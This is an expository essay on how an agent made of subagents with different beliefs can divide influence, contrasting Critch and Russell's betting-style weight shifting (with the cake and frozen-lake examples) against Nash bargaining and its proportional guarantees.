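# Nash bargaining among subagents with different beliefs, as an alternative to settling influence by bets

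## One agent, several opinions: the question and the terms it needs

Decision theory usually describes an agent, meaning anything that chooses between actions, as having one set of beliefs and one set of aims. Many agents don't fit this description well. Members of a committee can disagree, and one person can hold two views of the same question without knowing how to merge them. Theorists sometimes model such an agent as a group of *subagents*, each with its own beliefs and its own utility function, which measures how good each outcome is.

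A farmer has to decide in March what to sow. Sorghum will bring her a harvest worth 6 whatever the weather. Maize will bring 10 after a wet summer and nothing after a dry one. Decades of local rainfall records suggest that a wet summer is 80% likely, while a seasonal forecast she also trusts puts the chance at 20%. We can model her as two subagents, one for each view. The records subagent expects 8 from maize (80% of 10) and favours maize. The forecast subagent expects 2 from maize and favours sorghum. If the farmer weights the two views equally by averaging their probabilities, she gets 50%, values maize at 5, and sows only sorghum, just as she would have done without the records. She could instead sow half the land with each crop.

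The summer then turns out dry. Next March, should she give the records less weight, or keep giving them the half they started with? The dispute is over how much influence each part of an agent should start with and whether evidence should change it.

### Priors, credences and what subagents stand for

A *credence* is a degree of belief. It is sharp if it is one number, like the 80% above, and imprecise if it is a range or a set of numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) motivates imprecise credences by asking how likely it is that the global mean temperature will have risen by more than four degrees by 2080. Someone who answers 0.75 will find it hard to explain why the answer is not 0.7497. The entry represents an imprecise state of mind by a set of probability functions and pictures the set as a "credal committee", in which each function gives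 one member's opinion. A philosophical survey also titled *Imprecise Probabilities* calls the members "avatars", each with a sharp credence. A believer with imprecise credences is thus already close to being a group of subagents with sharp ones.

A *prior* is the set of probabilities a subagent has before the evidence in question arrives. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) studies several people who jointly set up a machine to act for them, and it takes each person's prior to be what that person believes when the machine starts work. It assumes that by then everyone knows what everyone else believes and nobody wants to revise their beliefs any further. In this usage, different priors are disagreements that remain after discussion.

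The subagents are a modelling device. They may stand for rival hypotheses in one mind, as with the farmer, or for conflicting aims. John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* describes an eater who will not swap pepperoni pizza for mushroom, or mushroom for pepperoni. No utility function over toppings reproduces that behaviour, but a committee of two does if one member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushrooms, and each has a veto. (A sequel, *Why Not Subagents?*, discusses the objection that such members would write contracts with each other until the whole acted like a single utility maximizer.) The subagents may also be actual people, such as those who share Critch and Russell's machine, or the experts in Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo's *Bargaining over Treatment Choice under Disagreement*, who hold different priors and must settle on one treatment after a dataset becomes public.

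The case for protecting a subagent's share is stronger when the subagent is a person than when it is a hypothesis. A person who loses a promised share has a complaint, but taking influence away from hypotheses that predict badly is roughly what learning is. The case is less clear for goals. Richard Ngo's essay *Coalitional agency* treats an agent's goals as subagents that bargain with one another, which requires assuming that the goals have some awareness of their situation. Ngo finds this plausible for large parts of an agent, such as a broad worldview, and less plausible for smaller parts.

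### Expected utility, weight and Pareto-optimality

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines the expected utility of an act as the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The farmer's two subagents calculated expected utility with different probabilities. An *expected-utility maximizer* is an agent whose choices all fit one probability distribution and one utility function. We assume that each subagent is one, but whether the group is one depends on how it combines its subagents.

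One way to combine them is to multiply each subagent's expected utility by a *weight*, which sets how much it counts in the group's choice, and add up the results. Weights are hard to interpret because utility scales have no common unit. If utility measures preference, a utility of 10 for Alice can't be compared with a utility of 10 for Bob. Doubling every number on Bob's scale and halving his weight leaves the group's choice unchanged, so "equal weights" means little until someone fixes the units.

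A plan is *Pareto-optimal* if no other plan would make one subagent better off without making another worse off. When the subagents disagree about the facts, this definition doesn't specify whose probabilities to use in judging who is better off. Critch and Russell let each party use its own. In their main example, Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake neither of them has seen. Each gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure that it is red and Bob is 90% sure that it is green. An even split gives them 20 each. Under another plan, Alice gets the whole cake if it is red and Bob gets it if it is green. Each then expects a utility of 27, which is 90% of 30. Both prefer this plan, so the even split is not Pareto-optimal when each party judges by its own beliefs.

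No outsider with a single probability for "red" could agree with both Alice and Bob. At 50% the plan is worth 15 to each, and no probability makes it worth at least 20 to both. They both expect to gain only because each relies on a belief that the other rejects. An agent that pursues every gain of this kind will bet a great deal.

### The independence axiom

Expected utility theory rests on several conditions. The most important here is the *independence axiom*, which requires that mixing the same third prospect into two options, with the same probability, not change which is preferred. Suppose a traveller prefers a week in Bangkok to a week in Amsterdam and is offered a choice of two prize draws, each decided by a coin toss. Heads means a week in Cardiff in either draw, while tails means Bangkok in one and Amsterdam in the other. If her preferences satisfy the axiom, she picks the draw with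 Bangkok, whatever she thinks of Cardiff, because heads brings the same result in both.

An agent whose choices break every version of this condition cannot be an expected-utility maximizer, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains. The entry also reports that many people break it, without seeming irrational, when they face a pair of lotteries that the economist Maurice Allais introduced in the early 1950s. *On The Independence Axiom*, an essay that argues for dropping the condition, compares it to Euclid's parallel postulate, which geometers found they could deny without contradiction.

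A group can be especially tempted to deny the axiom. Suppose the traveller is instead a couple, one of whom has always longed to see Cardiff. They may feel that, since heads would grant one partner's wish, tails should grant the other's. Their preference about what happens on tails then depends on what heads would have brought, which the axiom does not allow.

### Two rules for dividing influence

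Under one rule, the subagents bet their influence on their predictions. Critch and Russell illustrate this with Alice and Bob, who disagree about whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959 and bet $100 on it. The year affects nothing else that either of them will do, but it determines whom the person holding the stakes must pay. A group that makes such bets over its disagreements will come to act mainly for the members who gave the highest probability to what actually happened. Critch and Russell prove that a plan that is Pareto-optimal by the members' own priors must shift the members' weights in this way.

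Abram Demski's parable *The Bayesian Tyrant* shows the appeal of the rule, which is that nobody has to decide beforehand who is wise or what good reasoning looks like, because the bets will settle that. A king sets up a betting market to advise him. He takes offence at a trader known as the Fool, who profits without contributing any information of his own, and restricts the market to people who register their probabilities in advance and revise them by Bayes' rule. The Fool registers and keeps winning. "The money flows to he who can give the best odds," he tells the king. He does so well that some of the remaining traders give up and leave.

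Under the other rule, the subagents agree on terms that guarantee each of them a share of influence. The standard formal version is the Nash bargain, which selects the feasible outcome with the largest weighted product of the parties' expected gains over what they would get without a deal. Ngo describes an informal version and calls it speculative. In *Coalitional agency*, a subagent much less intelligent than the others can still hold considerable influence because it locked that influence in early, much as Ngo's childhood goals still affect Ngo's adult behaviour.

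Ngo asks what would make such a deal binding when nobody outside the agent enforces it and the earlier self that made the promise was badly mistaken. Ngo tentatively appeals to symmetry, since an agent that breaks its past self's commitments has little reason to expect its future self to honour the ones it makes today. That may be enough to sustain promises that are easy to keep, but it seems weaker for demanding ones, and another of Ngo's examples shows how demanding they can get. A medieval believer whose highest goal is for their soul to reach heaven later concludes that there are no souls and no heaven. To keep serving that goal unchanged, the former believer would have to act on increasingly convoluted hypotheticals in which God exists after all. Ngo uses the case to argue against freezing goals completely, and it is an equally good reason not to freeze a subagent's share when its picture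 of the world has proved badly wrong.

### Three things a guaranteed share can mean

Whether the agreement rule protects anyone depends on what it guarantees and when. "A guaranteed share" can mean at least three things, and they are not equivalent even in the cake example.

It may mean a minimum expected gain when the parties make the agreement, judged by each party's own beliefs at the time. Suppose Bob will reject any plan worth less than 20 to him. The bet on the colour is worth 27 to him, so it meets his minimum. The robot then opens the box, the cake is red, and Bob gets nothing. This doesn't break the agreement, because it met Bob's minimum when he signed and contained no promise about any later time.

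A fixed weight in every later decision is a different guarantee. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a weight of one half, which no observation can change, and the robot looks at the cake before maximizing the weighted sum of their utilities. Splitting the cake in half scores 20 and giving it all to either of them scores 15, so the robot splits it whatever its colour, as Bob hoped. But a fixed weight doesn't guarantee Bob any cake. With weights of 0.7 for Alice and 0.3 for Bob, giving Alice the whole cake scores 21 and splitting it scores 20, so Bob never gets any, even though his weight is secure. Likewise, the farmer's rainfall records had half the weight, but the chosen plan included no maize.

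Finally, the share may be control of part of the resources. Bob owns half the cake, or the farmer sets aside half her land for whatever the records favour. Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* describes financial markets in roughly these terms. The traders each hold some of the wealth, accept a trade only if it makes none of them worse off, and never spontaneously redistribute wealth among themselves. Ownership means Alice cannot outvote Bob, however large her weight. But Bob can still wager his half against hers on the colour of the cake, and by his own beliefs he should, because 27 is more than 20. Unless the agreement also forbids or limits such wagers, he will lose control of his half the first time he loses one.

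### What the choice means for sharp credences

If subagents settle their disagreements by betting, the group ends up choosing as though it had a single prior, and hence sharp credences. Philosophers who defend imprecise credences treat learning differently. On the standard assumption, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, each member of the credal committee updates on new evidence separately and drops out only if it had given that evidence a probability of zero. A member that had given it a probability of one in a million keeps the same standing as one that had been nearly certain of it. Under the betting rule, a member loses influence as soon as it forecasts badly, which works against the equal standing that keeps the committee's opinions spread out.

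Imprecise credences can lead to different choices than sharp ones. Anthony DiGiovanni's *Should you go with your best guess?* defends imprecise credences, which it calls indeterminate beliefs. It starts from a rule called maximality, under which an agent prefers one act to another only if it has the higher expected utility under every probability distribution in the set. For the farmer, maize has an expected utility of 8 under one distribution and 2 under the other, while sorghum has 6 under both, so she prefers neither. If the value of a good maize harvest rises from 10 to 10.1, she still prefers neither. With a sharp credence of 60% in a wet summer, she would have valued both crops at 6 before the increase and preferred maize after it.

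A bargain between her two subagents would differ from both. Maximality permits either crop, so she needs some other reason to choose, whereas a bargain gives a definite answer, which may be to divide the field between the crops. An agent whose subagents keep their different opinions and bargain is therefore not the same as an agent with imprecise credences, although both are hard to sum up in one number.

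DiGiovanni also insists that credences are judgements of how plausible things are, and that a probability distribution can fit someone's behaviour without describing what they believe. This limits what the betting rule could establish, because a group whose bets lead it to act on one prior may contain no member who believes that prior. Imprecise credences could still describe the group's opinions, but they would no longer affect what it does.

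## How bets between subagents produce one shared prior

The proof that betting leads a group to act on one prior builds on an older theorem about people who want different things but agree on the facts.

### Harsanyi's theorem

John Harsanyi published that theorem in 1955. If the members of a group all give the same probability to every outcome of every plan, and whoever acts for them chooses a Pareto-optimal plan, then that plan maximizes a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities, with fixed weights. One member may count ten times as much as another, and *Complete Class*, an essay on the foundations of decision theory, acknowledges that the weights need not be fair.

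The cake example illustrates the theorem if Alice and Bob agree that the cake is equally likely to be red or green. Betting the whole cake on its colour is then worth 15 to each of them, while an even split is worth 20. A robot that gives them equal weights splits the cake, and no other plan would be better for both of them.

In an interview with Daniel Filan on the AXRP podcast, Critch recalled finding that many seemingly different ways of combining preferences all reduced to weighted sums. Critch added that the theorem implicitly assumes shared beliefs. It treats the facts as available to everyone, but real people have only their beliefs about them.

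### Why fixed weights fail when beliefs differ

In the original example, Alice is 90% sure the cake is red, and Bob is 90% sure it is green. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. The robot has three possible actions if it sees a red cake and three if it sees a green one, so there are nine possible plans. The table shows each plan's expected value to Alice under her beliefs, then to Bob under his.

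| | If green, all to Alice | If green, split | If green, all to Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| If red, all to Alice | 30, 0 | 29, 18 | 27, 27 |
| If red, split | 21, 2 | 20, 20 | 18, 29 |
| If red, all to Bob | 3, 3 | 2, 21 | 0, 30 |

The even split is in the middle and the bet is at the top right.

Now suppose the robot looks at the cake and then maximizes a weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's utilities, with fixed weights *r* for Alice and 1 − *r* for Bob. Whatever colour it sees, it compares the same three scores: 30*r* for giving Alice everything, 20 for splitting, and 30(1 − *r*) for giving Bob everything. If *r* is below one third, Bob always gets the cake and Alice expects nothing. If *r* is between one third and two thirds, the robot always splits the cake and each expects 20. If *r* is above two thirds, Alice always gets the cake.

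The remaining cases are ties. When *r* is exactly one third, splitting the cake and giving it all to Bob have the same score, so the robot could let the colour decide between them. But Alice would never get more than half the cake, so she could not expect more than 20. The same goes for Bob when *r* is two thirds. The robot could carry out the bet by breaking ties only if giving everything to Alice and giving everything to Bob tied for the highest score. They tie only when *r* is one half, and then each scores 15, which is less than the split scores. Critch and Russell use these cases to prove that no fixed weighting gives both parties 27, and that each leaves at least one of them worse off than the bet would.

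Alice and Bob would stake the whole cake only if each were more than two thirds sure of winning. The first half of the cake is worth 20 to its owner, and the second half adds only 10. If each were only 60% sure, the bet would be worth 18 to each of them (60% of 30), so they would rather split the cake and get 20 each.

### From a set of plans to shifting weights

Critch and Russell's main theorem covers any finite sequence of steps in which an agent observes something and then acts. Each party has its own model of how the world will respond and its own utility function over everything that happens. The proof uses only geometry and Bayes' rule.

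It starts by letting the agent draw lots between several plans before doing anything else, and then stick to the plan it draws. Each party values a fair coin toss between two plans at the average of its values for the two. If we plot every plan as a point, with its value to Alice on one axis and its value to Bob on the other, the agent can also reach every point on the straight line between any two plans. The reachable points therefore form a convex shape, meaning one without dents or holes.

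Randomizing between options can rule out a plan that no single option beats. *Complete Class* gives an example with one option worth 2 on each of two scales, a second worth 1 and 10, and a third worth 10 and 1. Neither the second nor the third beats the first on both scales, but a coin toss between them has an expected value of 5.5 on each. The essay applies these numbers to one agent who does not know which of two worlds it is in, but the same math applies to two people who disagree.

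A Pareto-optimal plan lies on the upper right-hand edge of the shape. We can draw a straight line through any point on that edge so that the whole shape lies on one side, and the slope of the line gives a pair of weights. The plan at that point maximizes Alice's expected utility times her weight plus Bob's expected utility times his. With equal weights, the bet on the cake scores 27, its closest rivals score 23.5, and the even split scores 20. The bet also scores highest for any weight for Alice between 2/11 and 9/11, so she and Bob could disagree a good deal about how much each should count and still settle on the same plan.

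Like Harsanyi's weights, these are constant. They apply to whole plans, before anyone has seen the cake, and we calculate each party's expected utility using that party's own probabilities. The weights shift only when we consider what the agent does at a later step of the plan.

To answer that, Critch and Russell treat the weights as probabilities. Imagine a hidden coin that lands on Alice's side with a probability equal to her weight. If it does, the world works as Alice believes and the agent's reward is Alice's utility. Otherwise the world works as Bob believes and the reward is Bob's utility. A single agent facing this imaginary problem would value each plan at exactly the weighted sum. A plan is therefore Pareto-optimal for Alice and Bob if and only if it is the best plan for one agent with this one prior. (If one weight is zero, some plans that tie for best may not be Pareto-optimal.)

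The single agent never sees the coin, but its observations tell it something about how the coin landed. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it landed on Alice's side is proportional to her starting weight multiplied by the probability that her prior gave to the observations. At each step, then, the agent takes the action with the highest value of

w₁ × P₁(observations) × E₁[U₁] + w₂ × P₂(observations) × E₂[U₂]

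Here w₁ is Alice's starting weight, P₁ is the probability her prior gave to everything the agent has observed so far, and E₁[U₁] is the utility she would now expect from the action. The second half of the formula has the same terms for Bob. P₁ and P₂ take the agent's past actions as given, so its own choices don't count as evidence for either side.

With equal starting weights and a red cake, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Giving Alice everything scores 13.5, splitting scores 10 and giving Bob everything scores 1.5, so Alice gets the cake. A green cake swaps Alice's and Bob's figures, so Bob gets it. If the two had shared a prior, P₁ and P₂ would have been equal and the relative weights would not have changed, which is how Critch and Russell recover Harsanyi's theorem as a special case.

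These factors multiply over a series of observations. If Alice gave a probability of 80% to each event that occurs and Bob gave it 20%, each event multiplies the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's by four. After five such events, the ratio is about a thousand times what it was at the start.

*Complete Class* compares this with futarchy, the economist Robin Hanson's proposal that citizens vote on what they value and bet on how to achieve it. In a futarchy, a citizen who bets badly loses money but keeps an equal vote. Under Critch's theorem, the parties bet their votes. The essay calls this harsh but argues that Hanson's version misses possible gains, because parties who disagree would all expect to benefit from betting their votes too.

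### A robot on a frozen lake

In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built a small agent that follows the theorem. It moves around a grid called FrozenLake, which has two kinds of goal. One party wants it to reach goal 1 and believes every move succeeds. The other wants it to reach goal 2 and believes the ice is slippery, so that a move fails 20% of the time and the agent slides to a neighbouring square.

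In the first run the ice was not slippery. The agent set off towards goal 2, in the top right-hand corner. The first party was certain that each move would succeed and the second thought it 80% likely, so each success raised the first party's relative weight by a quarter. After eight successes in a row that weight had grown about sixfold, and in the ninth frame the agent turned downwards and headed for goal 1. In the second run the ice was slippery and the agent slid on its first move. The first party had considered this impossible, so its weight fell to zero and the agent went to goal 2.

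Desai and colleagues also estimated how much reward the losing party expected at each point on the route, since a party that expects nothing more from a deal may try to leave it. At each point, they ran 100 simulations using that party's beliefs about the world and averaged the reward. In the first run, the expectations of the party that believed the ice was slippery stayed high until the agent turned, then dropped sharply. In the second run, the losing party's expectations collapsed after one step.

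NIPS 2018 published its reviews alongside the paper. One reviewer asked for more experiments and for an environment the agent can only partly observe, which the theory allows. Another objected to the word "learning", because the agent worked out its behaviour from models it already had. Both points fairly limit what the grid experiment can show. The theorem's proof doesn't depend on the experiment, which mainly illustrates how abruptly influence can shift between parties. A party that regards an event as impossible can lose all its influence in one move, while a party that is only moderately overcautious loses influence slowly and may not notice until the agent changes direction.

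### From Pareto improvements to a common prior

Some people draw a more general conclusion from the theorem, that parties who take every Pareto improvement end up acting as if they had a common prior. Suppose two parties have different priors about something they will both observe. Whenever they find a plan that one of them expects to be better and neither expects to be worse, they adopt it. Once no such plan is left, their current plan is Pareto-optimal. By the theorem, it is then also the best plan for a single agent whose prior treats the parties' original priors as two rival hypotheses.

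This argument differs from a better-known one for agreement, which relies on a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann. Aumann's theorem implies that if two people start with the same prior, and each one's current opinion is common knowledge between them, those opinions must be the same. In the argument from Pareto improvements, the subagents start with different priors and come to agree only in their behaviour, so Alice can remain 90% sure of red indefinitely.

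The argument assumes that the parties will observe what they disagree about, but some bets never resolve. It also assumes that they know each other's beliefs. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), Critch's solo first version of the work, calls this assumption critical. In the interview with Filan, Critch doubted that people often have common knowledge of a disagreement. For example, two people may argue about whether a loss of privacy will cause distress without noticing that one of them counts mild unease as distress. In Critch's experience, longer conversation always reveals some confusion of this kind, or information that only one side had. Real agents also change their minds by thinking, without observing anything new, and Critch considers it a major shortcoming that the framework doesn't allow for this.

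These doubts weaken the argument as a description of two people. They matter less for subagents in one mind, which may share the same memories. But if a person can't say what probability each of two conflicting views gives an event, they have no exact odds at which to settle the bet.

The premise that the parties take every Pareto improvement is more contentious. One of the NIPS reviewers doubted that people would insist on it, since they often prefer a fair plan to a Pareto-optimal one that favours somebody else. Critch defends the premise on practical grounds. Each party has something to fall back on if the talks fail, and the others may not know how good it is. If the plan could be improved for one party without making the others worse off, leaving it as it is adds to the risk that this party walks away unnecessarily. The premise is therefore most plausible where a failed agreement would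 do serious harm. Critch is mainly worried about such cases, because countries or companies that can't agree to share a powerful AI system may fight over it.

But Critch does not recommend the rule the theorem describes, and told Filan that it could have many bad results. To show how, Critch imagined agreeing to record the podcast with software that Filan knew protected people's privacy poorly. Critch would have agreed only because of a false belief, and would have been worse off later. An AI system built on the theorem would settle a small bet of this kind at every step, and a party with poor information would keep losing influence. Filan replied that stock markets also reward those who know more, and that most people seem to tolerate them. Critch was unwilling to speak for most people and pointed to the Occupy Wall Street protests.

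*Complete Class* suggests that bets might not be so harsh in practice, because people would not choose to bet everything. The cake example only partly supports this. At 60% confidence Alice and Bob keep their halves, but at 90% each bets their whole half, even though half a cake is worth two thirds as much to them as a whole one. Diminishing returns therefore protect parties who disagree mildly much more than a party that is confident and wrong.

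The parties must also remain willing to honour the contract after one of them has lost a bet. Critch and Russell attach this condition to their suggestion that contracts should make their hidden bets explicit. In the frozen lake example, the second party's willingness would have been tested at the ninth frame.

### What "as if" means when the goals are the same

The significance of the conclusion depends on whether the subagents want the same thing. The farmer's two subagents both want the largest harvest and differ only over whether a wet summer is 80% or 20% likely. With equal weights, the hidden coin determines only which of them is right about the weather, because the reward is the same whichever way it lands. The mixture is then an ordinary prior that gives a wet summer a probability of 50%, and an ordinary utility function.

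After a dry summer, the weight of the rainfall records becomes 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 and the weight of the forecast becomes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so the records' share of the total falls from a half to a fifth. If the two sources make the same predictions the following March, the farmer should put the chance of a wet summer at 32%, which makes maize worth 3.2 and sorghum the better crop by a wide margin. A Bayesian with two hypotheses would update the weights in the same way. Neither subagent believes the 32%, but the farmer can easily adopt it as her own credence, and nobody has lost anything they cared about.

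### What "as if" means when the goals differ

Alice and Bob want different things, so the hidden coin determines both how the world works and whose utility counts. The mixture pairs each utility function with its owner's model of the world. Critch observes in the first version of the work that the resulting shift in weights resembles Bayesian updating algebraically but means something quite different. When the robot's weights shift, it changes whom it works for, whereas the farmer changes her mind about the weather.

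With equal weights, the mixture gives a red cake a probability of 50%, but we can't describe the robot as an agent that believes this and has some utility function over who gets how much cake. The robot scores giving Alice everything at 13.5 and splitting at 10 when the cake is red, but at 1.5 and 10 when it is green. An agent that valued only the division of the cake would rank those two options the same way for either colour.

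The robot is an expected-utility maximizer if its utility function can depend on the cake's colour. We can describe it as giving red a 50% chance and valuing a whole cake for Alice at 27 if the cake is red, but only 3 if it is green. Someone who watched the robot without knowing its history might conclude that it liked Alice to have red cakes and Bob to have green ones, though neither Alice nor Bob cares about colour.

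Once colour can affect the values, the 50% also loses much of its meaning. An agent that was 90% sure of red would make all the same choices if it valued Alice getting the whole red cake at 15 and its other values were adjusted to match. We cannot tell from the robot's behaviour which of these probabilities is its real one. The "shared prior" here is a convenient way to calculate a plan, and other priors would work just as well with suitably adjusted utilities.

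### Why this does not contradict the impossibility results

Two older results seem to rule out what Critch and Russell prove. In 1979 Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser studied groups that merge their members' probabilities, separately merge their utilities, and then maximize expected utility. They proved that if the group must adopt any probabilities on which all its members agree, no such method can respect every unanimous preference without making one member a dictator. In 1989 Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish studied two people who differ in both their probabilities and their utilities. They found that the only expected-utility maximizers who share every strict preference the two have in common are the two people themselves. Their result assumes that the value of a prize does not depend on the state of the world in which somebody receives it.

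We can check this with the cake example. An expected-utility maximizer that respects everything Alice and Bob agree on has to score plans by a weighted sum like the one in the proof, with weight *a* for Alice and *b* for Bob. Compared with the split, giving Alice everything changes the score by 9*a* − 2*b* if the cake is red and by *a* − 18*b* if it is green. Giving Bob everything changes it by *b* − 18*a* if the cake is red and by 9*b* − 2*a* if it is green. If the agent had one probability for red and did not care about colour, the ratio of the red change to the green change would be the same in both cases. Setting the two ratios equal and simplifying gives 85*ab* = 325*ab*. This holds only if *a* or *b* is zero, in which case the agent scores plans just as Bob or Alice alone would.

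Critch and Russell's agent avoids both results because it never merges beliefs separately from values and its standard for a good division depends on the cake's colour. It can therefore respect every preference Alice and Bob share, including their preference for the bet. An agent that ignored colour when dividing the cake would have to turn down that bet or adopt one side's beliefs and goals.

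## What a Nash bargain is and what it guarantees

A group can satisfy Critch and Russell's theorem with almost any starting weights, including weights that leave one party expecting next to nothing. Pareto-optimality therefore doesn't determine how subagents should divide the gains from acting together. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) proposed an answer for two people who would both benefit from a deal but have many to choose from.

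In one of Nash's examples, Bill and Jack own nine small goods between them and can barter but have no money. In the solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. On Nash's figures, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, and no other trade gives a larger product of their gains than 12 × 5 = 60. If Bill kept the ball, which is worth 2 to him and 1 to Jack, the gains would be 14 and 4. Their sum would rise from 17 to 18, but their product would fall to 56.

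### The weighted product

For subagents, the calculation starts from the disagreement point, which is what each of them gets if they reach no agreement. A subagent's gain from a plan is the utility it expects from that plan, by its own beliefs, minus the utility it expects at the disagreement point. Among the plans that give nobody a negative gain, the Nash bargain is the one with the largest value of

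gain₁^w₁ × gain₂^w₂ × …

The weights w₁, w₂ and so on add up to 1. In Harsanyi's theorem a weight multiplies a subagent's utility, but here it is an exponent. Nash's own formula has no exponents, which amounts to giving both parties the same weight.

Take Alice and Bob again, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The robot has already looked at the cake, so they have nothing left to bet on. If they can't agree, neither gets any cake. Maximizing the weighted sum gives Alice the whole cake, but this scores zero in the weighted product because Bob gains nothing. Splitting the cake scores 20. The robot can do slightly better by drawing lots, with a 90% chance of a split and a 10% chance that Alice gets it all. Alice then expects 21 and Bob 18, for a score of about 20.05, the maximum.

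Maximizing the product is the same as maximizing a weighted sum of the logarithms of the gains. A 1% increase in a gain raises its logarithm by the same amount however large the gain is, so the rule compares percentage changes. The logarithm also falls without limit as a gain approaches zero, so a Nash bargain never leaves a subagent with no gain if some plan would give every subagent a positive one.

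### The axioms

Nash listed conditions that a reasonable deal should meet and proved that only the rule of maximizing the product meets them all. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) state these conditions as four axioms in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*. They consider a person who doesn't know which moral theory is true and imagine a representative for each theory, so their bargainers are subagents too.

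One axiom is Pareto optimality, which means that no other available deal is better for some subagent and worse for none, when each subagent judges by its own beliefs. If there were such a deal, the subagents would still have a reason to keep bargaining.

Symmetry requires that subagents in identical positions gain equally. Nash describes it as equality of bargaining skill. Within one mind, it means that a view gets nothing extra for being older or for coming to mind more easily. Anyone who gives subagents unequal weights is deliberately breaking this axiom and needs a reason for the inequality.

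Scale invariance means that multiplying all of one subagent's utilities by the same positive number must not change the deal. If we double every number on Bob's scale, every plan's score rises by the same factor, 2 to the power of 0.3, and the robot draws the same lots as before. The weighted sum lacks this property, since doubling Bob's numbers raises the score for splitting the cake from 20 to 26, above the 21 for giving Alice everything. Nash didn't list this condition separately, because a utility function in his sense has no fixed unit.

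Subagents therefore don't need a common unit in order to bargain. This is useful when one represents a wish to rest and another a wish to help strangers, since nobody knows how to convert one into the other. A subagent also can't gain influence just by using bigger numbers. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a donor who is almost certain that she should pay for malaria nets but gives a tiny credence to a religion on which saving a soul is astronomically better than saving a life. The size of the number assigned to souls makes no difference in a Nash bargain, whereas in a weighted sum a large enough number would determine where the money goes.

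The remaining axiom is independence of irrelevant alternatives. If the subagents would choose a certain plan from a list, they should still choose it after other plans are deleted. Nash argues that two people who consider a deal fair should be willing to promise not to pursue some of the others, and such a promise has the same effect as deleting them. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) reports an objection by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, who suggested that the best outcome a party can hope for sets its level of aspiration. If Alice's best outcome disappears from the list, perhaps she should settle for less, even though she was never going to get that outcome.

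Despite its name, this axiom is different from the independence axiom, which concerns mixing prospects together, not changing the list of options. Nash assumes a version of the independence axiom for each bargainer separately, since otherwise they would not have utility functions, but the group they form can break it.

### The minimum each subagent can expect

Call the subagents' gains at the Nash bargain x₁, x₂ and so on, and call their gains under any other feasible plan y₁, y₂ and so on. The following inequality always holds:

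w₁y₁/x₁ + w₂y₂/x₂ + … ≤ 1

To see why, suppose the agent draws lots, following the other plan with a small probability *t* and the Nash bargain the rest of the time. The first subagent's gain changes from x₁ to x₁ + *t*(y₁ − x₁), which is a proportional change of *t*(y₁ − x₁)/x₁. For small *t*, the logarithm of the gain changes by about the same amount. The weighted sum of the logarithms therefore changes by about *t* times

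w₁(y₁ − x₁)/x₁ + w₂(y₂ − x₂)/x₂ + …

If this total were positive, the lots would score higher than the Nash bargain, which by definition has the highest score. So the total is at most zero, and since the weights add up to 1, rearranging gives the inequality.

Now let the other plan be the first subagent's favourite among those that leave nobody below the disagreement point. Then no term in the inequality is negative, so no single term can be more than 1, and x₁ must be at least w₁y₁. Each subagent expects to gain at least its weight multiplied by the most it could have gained. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and a cake worth 30, Alice's minimum is 21, which is exactly what she gets, and Bob's is 9, though he gets 18.

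This is a minimum expected gain at the time of the bargain, not a promise of any later weight or amount of cake.

*Online Nash Welfare Maximization Without Predictions* (2022) proves the same minimum for divisible goods. When *N* people divide the goods by maximizing the product of their utilities, each gets at least 1/*N* of the utility they would get from owning all the goods.

The bargain also guarantees a minimum to groups of subagents. Banerjee, Gkatzelis and colleagues (2022), in *Proportionally Fair Online Allocation of Public Goods with Predictions*, call the equal-weight form of the inequality proportional fairness, a term from research on sharing capacity in communication networks. They show that it protects every group in proportion to its size. Suppose three of ten equally weighted subagents favour similar plans. No plan is so good for all three that each would swap the bargain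 for a 30% chance of that plan and a 70% chance of gaining nothing. Several weak subagents with similar aims can therefore count on more than their separate minimums suggest.

### Comparison with a lottery for the leadership

Suppose the subagents drew lots for the leadership, each with a chance of winning equal to its weight. The winner would choose the plan but could not push anyone below the disagreement point. If every possible leader would leave the others with no gain, this lottery is worth exactly the minimum to each subagent, and the Nash bargain is at least as good for all of them. *An Axiomatization of the Nash Bargaining Solution* (de Clippel, 2004) proves this for equal weights. A subagent that expected to win the leadership outright would be harder to satisfy, which could threaten the deal's stability.

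The comparison can fail when one subagent's favourite plan also benefits another. In de Clippel's counterexample, one plan gives both parties 1, and another gives the first party 2 and the second party nothing. The second party would choose the equal plan, so a fair draw for who chooses gives the first party 1.5 on average. The Nash bargain gives both parties 1, which is half of the most the first party could get. The minimum therefore holds, but the first party would prefer the draw.

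At least one other rule gives the same guarantee. Under the rule in *Axiomatic bargaining theory* (2025), each of *n* parties gets one *n*th of its best possible gain, and they divide the rest equally. But dividing the rest equally requires a common unit, so this rule isn't scale invariant. De Clippel shows that for two parties, only the Nash bargain meets two conditions: it gives each party at least what a fair draw for the leadership would, and it stays the same when the disagreement point moves part of the way towards the deal. The proof assumes that each leader would leave the other party with no gain. The second condition is plausible for subagents that aren't sure whether their talks will fail. If they agree on a deal and then learn that it would still have a 50% chance of going through if talks broke down, they have no obvious reason to reopen it.

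### What a weighted sum can do instead

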